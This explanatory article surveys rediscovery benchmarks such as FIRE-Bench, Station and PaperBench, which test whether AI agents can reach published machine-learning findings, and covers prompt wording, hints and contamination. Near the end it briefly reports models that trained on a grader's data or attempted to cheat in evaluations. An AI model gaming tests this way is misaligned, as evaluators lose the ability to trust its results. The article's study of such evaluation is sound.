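# Rediscovery tests: can AI agents reach published machine learning findings without being told them?

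## What a rediscovery test is

A rediscovery test measures whether an AI system can do empirical research by having it investigate a question that human researchers have already answered. The testers pick a published study and give the system the study's research question, but hide its methods and results. The system has to design its own experiments, run them and state a conclusion. The testers then compare that conclusion with the published one.

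Rediscovery tests evaluate agents built on language models. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, called its training data. Current models can answer questions and write working code. An agent here is a language model that plans, writes and runs code, and reads the results over many steps without a human directing each one. Machine learning suits these tests because its experiments are inexpensive and quick to repeat, and an agent can run most of them from a command line.

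A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for rediscovery. It has 30 core tasks taken from papers about how language models behave, and ten more from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks. One of the core tasks makes a good example because it comes from a well-known paper with a finding simple enough to draw.

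### The "Lost in the Middle" task

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models use long inputs. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a stack of short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were distractors that a search system had ranked as relevant but that did not contain it. They gave the model the question and the whole stack, changed only the position of the answer passage, and measured how often the model answered correctly. They did this with stacks of 10, 20 and 30 passages.

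Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop could exceed 20%. With 20 or 30 passages, the model's lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

To turn this into a rediscovery task, Wang and colleagues give the agent a question: how does a model's accuracy depend on the position of the relevant information in its context (the text it receives as input)? The agent also gets data, access to models and some limits on the experiment. Everything an agent receives at the outset is its starting point. It does not get Liu and colleagues' design, so nobody tells it to slide one passage through a fixed stack of distractors. Nor does it get their conclusion. That U-shaped curve is the held-out finding, and *Lost in the Middle* is the source paper. (Du and Chung (2026),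 in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, call it the "oracle paper.")

Wang and colleagues publish the final report of one agent that attempted this task. The agent used a setup close to that of Liu and colleagues. It gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 20 passages, put the answer passage in each of the 20 positions, and asked 200 questions per position, 4,000 in all. Accuracy was 53.4% for the first five positions, 42.7% for the middle ones and 45.1% for the last five. The agent concluded that accuracy is highest when the answer comes early, lowest in the middle, and slightly higher again at the end. The early advantage in this U-shaped pattern is clear, but by the agent's own statistics the rise at the end was too small to distinguish from chance.

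Another agent on the same task reported only that accuracy is highest at the beginning and falls later. Wang and colleagues counted this as an analysis error because the agent overlooked a slight recovery at the end in its own results.

Someone has to decide whether the agent's statement matches the held-out finding, for example whether "a mild rebound" counts as half of a U-shaped curve. Because there are many agents, tasks and repeated runs, testers usually use a second language model, called a judge model, to make this comparison. FIRE-Bench compares the two claim by claim, so an agent can earn partial credit.

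One paper found the U-shaped curve in the models of 2023, but it may not hold for other models. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews later work in which some models favor the start of the input, others favor the end, and the pattern shifts with the task and the length of the input. Meanwhile, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a U-shape mathematically for models that have had no training. An agent that ran the experiment on a recent model might get a different curve and be right about that model, so a fair task has to steer the agent toward conditions under which the published result should appear. Another worry with this example is that newer models may have been trained on the source paper, which has been public since July 2023.

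### Why ask for a known answer

Rediscovery tests use questions that have already been answered because new findings are hard to check. Wang and colleagues point out that checking one can take laboratory experiments or large studies with human experts. Machine learning findings are easier to check, but a specialist still has to read the agent's code, look for mistakes, rerun the important parts and search the literature for earlier versions of the claim. With a known finding, most of that work is already done, so the tester can mark the answer as soon as it arrives and compare twenty agents on the same question.

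Du and Chung study Station, an environment in which several agents run experiments and read one another's papers. For three rediscovery tasks, they split each source paper's main findings into about ten parts before any agent started, and an automated grader checked the agents' reports against this list. They also set two exploratory tasks with no source paper, so they had to screen the agents' findings by hand, compare them with related work and try to validate the ones that looked promising.

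The known answer can be unpublished. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces "shadow evaluations," in which agents work on the research question of a paper that has not yet been published, and that paper's authors grade the agents' work. The finding cannot be in the training data or on the web. But the graders know that an AI wrote the work and have already answered the question in their own way, which could bias them.

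### How it differs from replication

Replication means repeating a study whose method and result the agent already knows. The standard example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at OpenAI from 20 papers presented at a 2024 machine learning conference. The agent receives the entire paper and a sheet of clarifications from its authors. It may browse the internet but may not look at the authors' code. It has to write all the code needed to reproduce the paper's empirical results when the testers run it on a fresh machine. A judge model then marks the submission against a checklist that the benchmark's makers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 items in total.

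*Lost in the Middle* is not among those 20 papers. If it were, the agent would read which models to use, how many passages to include, that it should vary the answer passage's position among them, and that the resulting curve should be U-shaped. It would still have to turn the paper into working code, which is hard, and fill in what the paper leaves out. But it would not have to think of the experiment, and if its first plot were flat, it would know that something had gone wrong. An agent in a rediscovery test would not know this, because a flat line might be the correct result.

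Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own tasks. They give the agent the broader question that a paper's main figure helps answer, because giving it the fully specified experiment behind that figure would turn the task back into replication.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes how much replication benchmarks vary in what they give the agent. In some, the agent gets a finished reproduction and only has to score it. Others supply the original code to run, a program with pieces missing, or just the paper. Falck and colleagues' own tasks are close to rediscovery. Their agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour to produce that figure by experiment. It never sees the original plot, but this is still replication because it has the method and the rest of the text.

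Agents have become much better at this kind of work. In 2025, the best agent that Starace and colleagues tested averaged 21.0% on PaperBench. On *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a different benchmark that covers several sciences, GPT-6-Astra averaged 59% partial credit but passed the threshold for full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, an older test of reproducing published results, the top score rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025. The maintainers declared the benchmark solved, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). All these scores are weak evidence of whether an agent could have come up with the experiments.

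### Higher scores and free papers

In many benchmarks, the agent's task is to raise a score. MLE-bench uses machine learning competitions. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), the agent gets a language model that has been through only the first, general stage of training, and has to train it further to improve its scores on a set of exams. The agent may not train on the exam questions, tamper with the grading program or swap in a different model. The testers then run the exams and record the score.

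Single-metric benchmarks are easy to grade and their results are hard to dispute, but an agent can raise a score without learning why it rose. An agent asked to improve a model's accuracy on Liu and colleagues' questions might succeed by writing a better prompt or filtering out weak passages, and never find out that the position of a passage matters. Wang and colleagues object that a single metric gives only a limited view of an agent's scientific reasoning. A rediscovery test requires the agent to state how something behaves and support that statement with experiments.

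At the other extreme, an agent can choose its own topic and write a whole paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, the best-known system of this kind. This setup comes closest to what people usually mean by automated research, and it is the hardest to grade because no reference answer exists. Testers can send the papers to human reviewers, who are slow and already overworked, or have a language model review them. A favorable review from either shows that a paper reads like good research, but it doesn't establish whether the main claim is true, which a rediscovery test can check.

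### Findings, methods and ideas

Researchers use "rediscovery" to mean several things, and the differences affect what a good score means. FIRE-Bench tests whether an agent can recover an empirical finding, which is a fact about how models behave, such as the U-shaped curve. The agent has to get the fact right, but it may use any sound experiment to find it.

An agent can also try to recover a method that performs well. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that each proposed a new technique, removed the technique from each paper's code, and left the data, the older techniques and the grading program in place. One task concerns tokenizing materials science articles, which means splitting their text into the units a language model reads. The agent sees a results table with an empty row for its method and has 12 hours and $10 of model usage to fill it.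 Garikaparthi and colleagues grade the agent with the source paper's metrics and report its score as a fraction of the paper's score.

That makes ResearchGym very similar to the benchmarks that only reward a higher score, except that it has a hidden human solution that shows how high the score can go. "Rediscovery" describes this test only loosely, because the grading program never checks whether the agent's method resembles the paper's. An agent could match the paper's performance with a completely different technique and get full marks.

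The third target is a research idea, with no experiments. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) give a language model the titles and abstracts of works that a paper cites and that were published before it, and ask for five hypotheses. A judge model then decides whether each one matches the idea of the hidden paper. For *Lost in the Middle*, the model would receive the earlier works that Liu and colleagues cite and be asked what study came next. It could correctly guess that someone would test the effect of position without having any evidence about the shape of the curve. Because the model runs no code, it is not an agent in the sense used here, and a match is evidence of its grasp of the literature rather than its ability to carry out a study.

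## What the agent is told at the start

A published paper contains a question, experiments and an answer. Whoever builds a rediscovery task has to separate these and decide how much to tell the agent. If the agent is told too much, it only has to carry out someone else's plan, but with too little information it may use its whole budget on a sensible experiment unrelated to the held-out finding.

### Turning a paper back into a question

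Wang and colleagues use a "research-problem tree," an outline of a paper's reasoning that runs from its broadest question down to individual experiments. The root is the broadest question, usually taken from the title, abstract or introduction. The intermediate nodes are narrower questions that the researchers raised on the way to answering it. Each branch ends in a leaf, one fully specified experiment with a dataset, a method or model, and a measure. Every leaf must correspond to a reported result, such as a figure or table.

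*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a useful example because Wang and colleagues print the full prompt they made from it. Huang and colleagues studied whether a language model gets more answers right when it reviews its own work. Simplified to a single branch, the tree looks roughly like this:

- Root: Can language models correct their own reasoning?
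- Intermediate question: How do self-correction methods affect performance on math, commonsense and multi-step questions?
- Leaf: Have a model answer questions from three named datasets, ask it to review and revise its answers, and compare the share of correct answers before and after.

To make a task, Wang and colleagues choose a leaf behind one of the paper's main figures or tables. The leaf's result becomes the held-out finding, and they use the parent question as the prompt. They also give the agent the leaf's datasets and measure so that the agent's results can be compared with the published ones.

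In this case the agent gets the intermediate question and three datasets: GSM8K (school math problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The agent must count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. It may query two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, up to 300 times each. Nobody tells the agent which self-correction methods to try, how many rounds of review to run, or whether to tell the model that its first answer was wrong.

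Giving the agent the leaf would settle all of those choices and turn the task back into replication. An agent given the parent question can also fail by designing a poor experiment.

The inherited parts still shape what the agent does. One agent collected a first answer and two revisions for 30 questions from each dataset, using 270 queries per model, just within the limit. It had tried 50 questions per dataset in a pilot, but that would have exceeded the limit. With only 30 questions, a single answer moves accuracy by more than three percentage points. The agent concluded that self-correction strongly improves GPT-4o's math, from 63% to 97%, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. But OpenAI released GPT-4o after Huang and colleagues did their study, so the starting point included a model that the held-out finding didn't cover.

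Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 Pro, extract the trees. They told it to derive every node from the paper alone and to flag missing information as uncertain. Human annotators then rated five of the trees, a small sample, on criteria such as completeness and invented content, and the average ratings were between 4.8 and 5 out of 5. Even a faithful tree can produce an uneven set of tasks, because it follows the authors' own account of their reasoning, and the breadth of the parent question depends on how they divided up their problem. The same procedure gave FIRE-Bench a broad question, whether language models learn representations of the real world or just a collection of superficial statistics, and a narrow one, whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for certain racial groups.

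### Which papers qualify

Wang and colleagues searched the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of three leading machine learning conferences for papers about language models. They used a small model to pick out those that mainly analyze how language models behave. This removed papers whose main contribution was a new architecture, a benchmark, a training algorithm or a theory, and left about 50 candidates. (They didn't apply the conference rule strictly: *Lost in the Middle* appeared in a journal, and the study of racial bias in a medical one.)

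Two of the authors then read the candidates and kept the 30 that met three conditions. The experiments had to use only public datasets and models. The core experiments had to run within 24 hours on modest hardware, such as a single 80 GB GPU, without large-scale training. The paper had to report specific, non-trivial findings backed by figures or tables.

The first condition rules out work on a company's private chat logs or unreleased models. The compute limit rules out most research on how to train large models, including studies of how performance grows with model size. The requirement for specific findings rules out papers that offer mainly impressions or open questions, because a grader would have nothing definite to check. In most of the remaining papers, researchers query existing models under different conditions and compare the answers. A high score on FIRE-Bench is therefore evidence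 that an agent can do that kind of study, and much weaker evidence that it can do research that takes weeks of training.

The choice of questions also gives the agent a clue, because every question led to a result that someone thought worth publishing. An agent that recognizes the format can guess that the variable named in the question probably matters, although this guess would be wrong for papers with negative findings, like the one by Huang and colleagues.

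### The materials that come with the question

An agent's starting point also includes the objects it will study. In two of the three rediscovery tasks that Du and Chung set in Station, the agents receive a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an already trained network.

One checkpoint is a network that learned by trial and error to play a box-pushing puzzle. The agents have to find out whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its moves. The other is a language model, and the agents have to find out whether its outputs have "low-rank structure" that can support prediction or generation. This means that a large table of the model's outputs can be approximately rebuilt from a small number of patterns. Station's agents recovered 75.8% of the sub-findings on the puzzle task and 70.4% on the language model task.

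The remaining task is about recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The agents must work out how these networks represent time and divide limited memory between storing more features and storing them for longer. They get a memory exercise, in which a network must recall an input after a fixed delay, and an environment for training and analysis. They must train the networks themselves, and they recovered only 41.9% of the sub-findings.

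Du and Chung report that the agents often worked on improving the networks' memory performance and paid less attention to how the networks store and forget information, the subject of the source paper. They take the lower recovery as a sign of how hard tasks become when agents have more freedom. This is plausible, since an agent that trains a network immediately has a number to try to raise. An agent given a checkpoint can also infer that the finding is somewhere inside that network, while an agent that trains its own might produce networks that never show the published effect. But the three tasks differ in topic and wording as well as in materials. To isolate the effect of the checkpoint, Du and Chung would have to rerun the memory task with trained networks supplied.

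The materials can also be much richer, as with ResearchGym's stripped repositories, or much sparser, as with Reconstruction's bibliographies.

### Measuring the effect of a hint

Keeping the finding fixed and varying the hints is a cleaner way to measure how much information helps an agent. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) does this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three minutes. They published the code for every record, so each improvement is a known result that an agent can try to reach.

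The benchmark has 19 tasks. In each one, the agent gets the code for one record and has to match the speed of the next. It may get no hint, or one or more of these three:

- pseudocode, an outline of the change in the form of program steps
- a description of the change in ordinary prose
- a "mini-paper" that summarizes the change

Zhao and colleagues score the agent by the fraction of the human speedup that it recovers:

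$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{old}}$ is the training time of the record the agent starts from, $t_{\text{new}}$ is the training time of the next human record, and $t_{\text{agent}}$ is the training time the agent reaches. If the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that gets down to 9 minutes scores 50%, and an agent that changes nothing scores zero.

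Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table shows the averages with hints. Each range covers five ways of organizing the agent's search, such as making many independent attempts or repeatedly improving the best one.

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose description | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
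| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

These models date from early 2025, so their absolute scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Pseudocode helped o3-mini far more than prose about the same change, presumably because it is closer to the code the agent has to write. Even with the improvement fully described, the best combination recovered less than half of the speedup. Most of that agent's shortfall came from trouble implementing the idea, and an agent with that trouble also won't get credit for ideas it thinks of itself but can't implement.

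A hint can also lower the score. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that with a hint it tried to implement complicated changes and produced broken code, whereas without one it often left the program as it was. They also tested a record that relied on a software module released in August 2024, possibly too late for the models to have learned about it. When they added the module's documentation to the prompt, both models they tested scored slightly lower.

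*InnovatorBench* (2025) also found mixed results. Agents given the reference solution as a hint scored higher on designing loss functions and rewards, the formulas that determine what a model learns, but lower on constructing, filtering and augmenting training data. The paper's explanation is that design tasks require exploration, which the hint makes unnecessary, while on data tasks the agents tried to copy the solution exactly and couldn't code it correctly.

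Hints may also keep an agent from trying other approaches. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compares agents given an ordinary paper with agents given a structured record of the research that includes rules of thumb and failed attempts. The agents with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one task, the agent with the record settled on the key idea after 9 minutes, while the other agent took 395. But the agents with the record finished behind on two of the five tasks, and in one of those cases the agent stuck with the design recommended in the record.

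### Removing code instead of adding hints

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) varies how much code the agent is given. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, starts with the complete code of four papers whose results other researchers had already replicated, then removes between one and five functions, each about 26 lines long on average. The agent gets the remaining code, the paper without its numerical results, and the commands that run the experiments. It passes if all of its results are within 5% of those from the original code.

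With one function missing, the best agent passed 36.5% of the time. With two missing, the best pass rate was 9.6%, and with five most models were close to zero. Some of this drop is expected, because an agent with a 36.5% chance of restoring any one function would restore two about 13% of the time (0.365 × 0.365) if the attempts were independent. The actual rate is a little lower, so removing a second function also seems to make each one harder to restore, probably in part because the surrounding code contains information about the missing piece. Kim and colleagues found that agents could often fill in a single function without the paper, but that the paper mattered more when more code was missing.

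All of this is still replication, because the agent knows the method throughout. But it shows that a tester who withholds a paper but supplies most of its code reveals a good part of the method.

### Newer speedrun results

Agents have improved a lot on the speedrun since Zhao and colleagues tested them. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a version of the competition that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents start from a tuned program that needs 3,290 steps. The human record is 2,600. The agents have no internet access, and they know that a better method exists but get no description of it.

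The best run, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 564 of the 690 steps (81.7%) between the baseline and the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Zhao and colleagues averaged over 19 separate improvements and several runs, while Prime Intellect reports each model's best run toward a single target. Prime Intellect notes that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and that the winning ingredients resembled ones already in the literature.

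The budget made a large difference. After 24 hours, Fable 5's best run had reached 3,010 steps, about 41% of the gap. It took 8.7 days to reach 81.7%. Agents can look much weaker under a fixed compute budget. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a top score of 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on NanoGPT-Bench, which measures how much of five months of human speedrun progress an agent recovers.

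Prime Intellect cut off internet access because agents in its previous experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly from focusing too much on improvements people had already submitted. Those agents did set records, with Opus 4.7 reaching 2,930 steps against a human baseline of 2,990, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). But an agent that can read other people's submissions is closer to recombining known techniques than to rediscovering them.

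In the offline runs, Prime Intellect's instructions also included a slightly high estimate of how much results vary by chance from one training run to the next. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this variation itself instead of trusting the estimate. Those runs are concentrated at the top of the results table, so strong agents evidently check at least some of what they are told.

### How the wording gives away the experiment

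In a rediscovery test, the most important hint is usually the question. The question for *Lost in the Middle* mentions position, so the agent knows at once what to vary. It doesn't have to think of testing position, which was arguably the most creative step in the original study.

A small example shows how much this is worth. Suppose an agent wants to study how language models use long inputs, and has three choices to make:

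- the task: answering questions from passages, summarizing them, or looking up an entry in a list
- what to vary: the position of the key passage, the number of passages, how similar the distractors are, the formatting, the wording of the question, or the language
- what to measure: accuracy, stated confidence, how often the model declines to answer, or how often it cites the right passage

That makes 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 possible experiments, only one of which matches the held-out finding. The agent in the published run spent 4,000 queries on position alone. The difference it found between early and middle positions was 4.79 times its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. Researchers usually want a ratio of at least 1.96. The ratio is proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so if the agent had divided its 4,000 queries equally among all 72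 experiments, each would have received about 56, and the same difference would have been only about 0.56 times its standard error.

| Wording of the question | Experiments left open | Queries for each | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well do language models use long inputs? | 72 | 56 | 0.6 |
| What affects a model's accuracy when it answers questions from a stack of passages? | 6 | 667 | 2.0 |
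| How does that accuracy depend on the position of the relevant passage? | 1 | 4,000 | 4.8 |

With the vague wording, the agent would run the right experiment but see only noise, and with the medium wording the result would be borderline. A competent agent, though, would run small pilots, drop the unpromising ones and use what it knows of the literature instead of dividing its budget equally. The lists are also arbitrary, and longer ones would make the vague question look even worse. But the specific wording leaves only one experiment to run, however long the lists are.

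Even the specific wording doesn't reveal the result. Accuracy might rise or fall with position, stay flat, or peak or dip in the middle. The agent still has to choose which positions to test, and it will miss the dip if it compares only the first and the last.

Some questions reveal more than this. One FIRE-Bench question asks whether adding more model-written detail to simulated people systematically makes a simulated population less realistic. This gives the agent the variable, the outcome and the suspected direction of the effect, which it only has to confirm. Of the 30 core questions, 18 begin as yes-or-no questions, so their main point has only two possible answers.

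The scores fit this explanation only partly. Wang and colleagues score each run from 0 to 100, combining the share of published claims the agent recovered with the share of its own claims that were correct. The four agents they tested averaged 75 on the question about simulated people and 70 on the one about position. They averaged 21 on a much more open question, how fair language models are when they allocate resources among demographic groups.

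But the question about race and medical costs averaged only 11, even though it specified the model, the variable, two outcomes and the suspected direction. It left out the control used in the source paper, where the researchers first removed every sign of race from the patients' notes and then put back a single label. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the agents' failure to set up this comparison. Naming the variable seems to help most when the rest of the design is routine.

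These comparisons also can't separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the task, because each task has only one wording. A better experiment would test a single paper under all three wordings in the table, with the same data, models and budget. This would show how much of an agent's score depends on how the question was worded, and so how far the wording guided the agent to the result.

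## Why results from after the training cutoff are chosen

An agent may have learned the answer in training, no matter how vague the question is. Training data that includes text from 2024 probably contains *Lost in the Middle* and later papers that repeat its main finding in a sentence. Researchers call it contamination when an agent has access to the held-out finding, through its training data or by looking it up.

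An agent that remembered the U-shaped curve would know to test the middle of the stack as well as the ends, and which bumps to report if the plot was noisy. Even if it ran a real experiment, the result would be little evidence that it could find the curve without being told, because it would probably have reached the same conclusion from a much worse experiment.

A small calculation shows how far memory can distort a score. Suppose an agent remembers a fraction $m$ of the held-out findings well enough to get credit for them, and reaches a fraction $a$ of the others by experiment. Its score $s$ is then

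$$s = m + (1 - m)\,a$$

A score alone isn't enough to tell how many findings an agent remembered and how many it reached by experiment. An agent that scores 50% and remembers none of the findings has reached half of them by experiment. Another agent with the same score that remembers 40% of the findings has reached only one in six of the rest by experiment (0.10 ÷ 0.60).

Testers therefore prefer findings published after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which the developer says the training data contains little or nothing. Garikaparthi and colleagues built ResearchGym from 2025 conference papers for this reason, though they say only that the papers "likely" came out after the cutoffs of widely used models.

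### Why a cutoff date is a loose guard

Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint, a version that hasn't yet been through peer review, months before a conference publishes the work. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, the source paper for one FIRE-Bench task, appeared at a conference in July 2024 but had been online since May 2023. ICLR, one of the conferences FIRE-Bench draws on, also makes submissions public for review in the autumn before its spring meeting. A tester who goes by conference dates can therefore count a paper as later than the training cutoff when its text was already online before it.

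The cutoff is also approximate. Developers give a date but don't usually list the documents they trained on. The first, general stage of training may stop at that date, but developers then train the model further on conversations, worked problems and other material, some of it written after it. The model can learn a finding from this material even if it never sees the paper.

Papers published after one model's cutoff may fall before the cutoff of a newer model. Garikaparthi and colleagues first tested GPT-5, whose cutoff is September 30, 2024, and then ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on the same five tasks. The models that Du and Chung used in Station have cutoffs as late as January 2026. A model with that cutoff could have been trained on all five ResearchGym papers and all 30 core FIRE-Bench papers. Testers can keep adding tasks, as the FIRE-Bench team plans to, but then scores from different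 years come from different sets of tasks.

### Comparing older and newer papers

If memory inflates scores, agents should do better on papers from before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues checked this for two models, o4-mini (cutoff June 1, 2024) and GPT-5, both running in the open-source agent framework OpenHands.

A plain comparison would be misleading if the older papers posed easier questions. So Wang and colleagues first rated every task from 1 to 3 on each of three scales: how many stages the study needs, how carefully it has to control for other explanations, and how complicated the analysis is. Totals of 3 or 4 count as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. *Lost in the Middle* got the minimum, 3, and the study of race and medical costs got 8. The table shows the average scores, with the number of tasks in parentheses.

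| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Older papers don't have a consistent advantage in this table, and Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no strong sign of contamination. But GPT-5's scores look quite different when averaged over all its tasks:

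$$\text{before: } \frac{6(62.3) + 7(44.5) + 5(22.6)}{18} \approx 44 \qquad \text{after: } \frac{1(61.6) + 6(23.1) + 5(31.0)}{12} \approx 30$$

A drop of about 15 points would be serious. Much of it comes from the mix of tasks, though, since six of the 18 older tasks are easy and only one of the 12 newer ones is. Giving the three difficulty levels equal weight removes this effect:

$$\text{before: } \frac{62.3 + 44.5 + 22.6}{3} \approx 43 \qquad \text{after: } \frac{61.6 + 23.1 + 31.0}{3} \approx 39$$

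The gap is now less than five points. With equal weighting, though, the only easy task from after the cutoff counts for a third of the newer average. That task is to find out whether reasoning models mention in their written reasoning that they used a hint. GPT-5 averaged 61.6 on it over three runs, with a standard deviation of 33.6, so a different three runs could easily have changed the gap by several points.

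The variation in scores between tasks at each level gives a rough margin of error for the gap. If newer easy tasks vary as much as older ones, the standard error is about 7.6 points, and the results are compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage for older papers to a 20-point advantage. FIRE-Bench is too small to detect moderate contamination, and Wang and colleagues call the analysis coarse and say it doesn't prove that contamination is absent.

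The table also disagrees with other figures in the paper. It gives GPT-5 an average of 31.0 over five hard tasks from after the cutoff, but the individual task scores average 22.5 over six, and an appendix also gives 22.5. Using the individual scores lowers the overall average from 44 to 29 and the equally weighted average from 43 to 38. The change is small, but it undercuts one of the paper's arguments, that both models did better on the newer hard tasks, because GPT-5 did about equally well on the older and newer ones.

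For o4-mini, the sorting of papers is doubtful. Its average of 42.1 on newer easy tasks matches the individual scores only if the paper on snowballing hallucinations and two others that had been online since February 2024 all count as newer than June 2024. Moving all three to the older group gives averages of about 53 on five older tasks and 32 on two newer ones. The drop on easy tasks then grows from 17 points to 21, but it is based on even fewer newer tasks.

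Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the ten extra tasks on computer vision and neural networks, and the equally weighted gap for GPT-5 shrank to about one point, 39.5 against 38.6. The smaller gap is only weak evidence against an effect of memory. Nine of the ten added papers predate GPT-5's cutoff, and GPT-5 averaged only 13.3 on the ten tasks, partly because it ran over the time limit on three. These failures lowered the average for older papers for reasons unrelated to memory.

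A cleaner check would compare two models on papers that only one of them could have seen in training, because both would then face tasks of the same difficulty. Four of the source papers first appeared online between the two models' cutoffs. GPT-5 beat o4-mini by an average of 15 points on those four tasks and by 5 points on the other 26, as we would expect from contamination. But the four differences are +37, +26, +7 and −8, so this could easily be chance. With 40 or 50 such papers, this check would be much more informative than the comparison by date.

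### Does running the experiment make memory harmless?

As a second defense, Wang and colleagues argue that even if the agent has seen the source paper, it still has to write working code, run it and draw its conclusion from the actual output.

Some of their own results support this. The study of race and medical costs was published before GPT-5's cutoff, yet GPT-5 scored zero on it in all three runs, so exposure to a paper doesn't guarantee a match. Agents also don't always repeat what they may have read. The agent that tested self-correction contradicted the title of a well-known paper, so it was evidently reporting its own data.

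But in FIRE-Bench, most errors come from planning the study and drawing conclusions, not from writing and running code. Memory helps most with these steps, because an agent that remembers the finding knows which comparison to make and what pattern to look for in the results. The scoring doesn't detect this use of memory, because it compares only the agent's stated conclusion with the published one.

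The *Lost in the Middle* runs show how easily remembering a paper could affect a score. One agent reported a rise at the end of the stack that was too small to distinguish from chance, and another lost credit for overlooking one. Nothing indicates that the successful agent remembered the paper, but an agent that expected a U-shape would have been more likely to mention the rise, which would have earned it credit.

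The defense is stronger where the grader requires evidence. In Station, the judge model credits a sub-finding only if the report also contains results that directly support it, so an agent can't earn credit just by stating a remembered conclusion. But it can still use the memory to decide which experiment to run, and the resulting evidence would be genuine.

### Looking the answer up

An agent with internet access doesn't need to remember the paper, because it can search for it. Testers guard against this in several ways.

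Du and Chung disabled internet access throughout their Station runs. This is the simplest and safest choice, but it means that the agents, unlike human researchers, can't check what anyone outside Station has already tried. They can only read one another's papers.

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents search the web but blocks the original publications and the literature sites that carry their content, both in search results and when an agent tries to open a page. In each of its 26 problems, which come from six sciences, an agent runs experiments to find a mechanism behind a puzzling observation. Geng and colleagues note that blocking pages doesn't help if the model was trained on the research. A blocklist would also have to cover every page that reveals the finding. For a paper as well known as *Lost in the Middle*, that includes blog posts, lecture notes and every later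 paper that mentions the U-shaped curve.

Wang and colleagues relied on instructions rather than a blocklist, which they considered technically infeasible for companies' own agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They told the agents to do their own exploration, then inspected the logs and found no attempt to retrieve the source papers.

That may have been enough for the agents of August 2025, when they ran most of their experiments, but newer agents are more resourceful. Anthropic's report on tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a forecasting task in which the model found the data the grader used and trained on it. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in cybersecurity tests. Neither case involved looking up a paper, but an agent that would train on the grader's data might also open the source paper, so a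 tester who allows it online has to read the logs closely.

### Could Station's agents have known the answers?

Station's agents had no internet access, so they could only have seen the findings in their training data. The three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, have training cutoffs between January 2025 and January 2026. Du and Chung give April 2025 as the date of the earliest source paper, which is about the network that plans its moves in a box-pushing puzzle. They acknowledge that they can't rule out prior exposure.

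The overlap is probably larger than these dates suggest. ICLR accepted that paper for its 2025 meeting, so a version was probably public in October 2024, before all of the cutoffs. The other two source papers come from the 2026 meeting and were probably public by October 2025, before the latest cutoff. The agents also recovered more from the oldest paper than from the other two, as one would expect if they remembered some of it.

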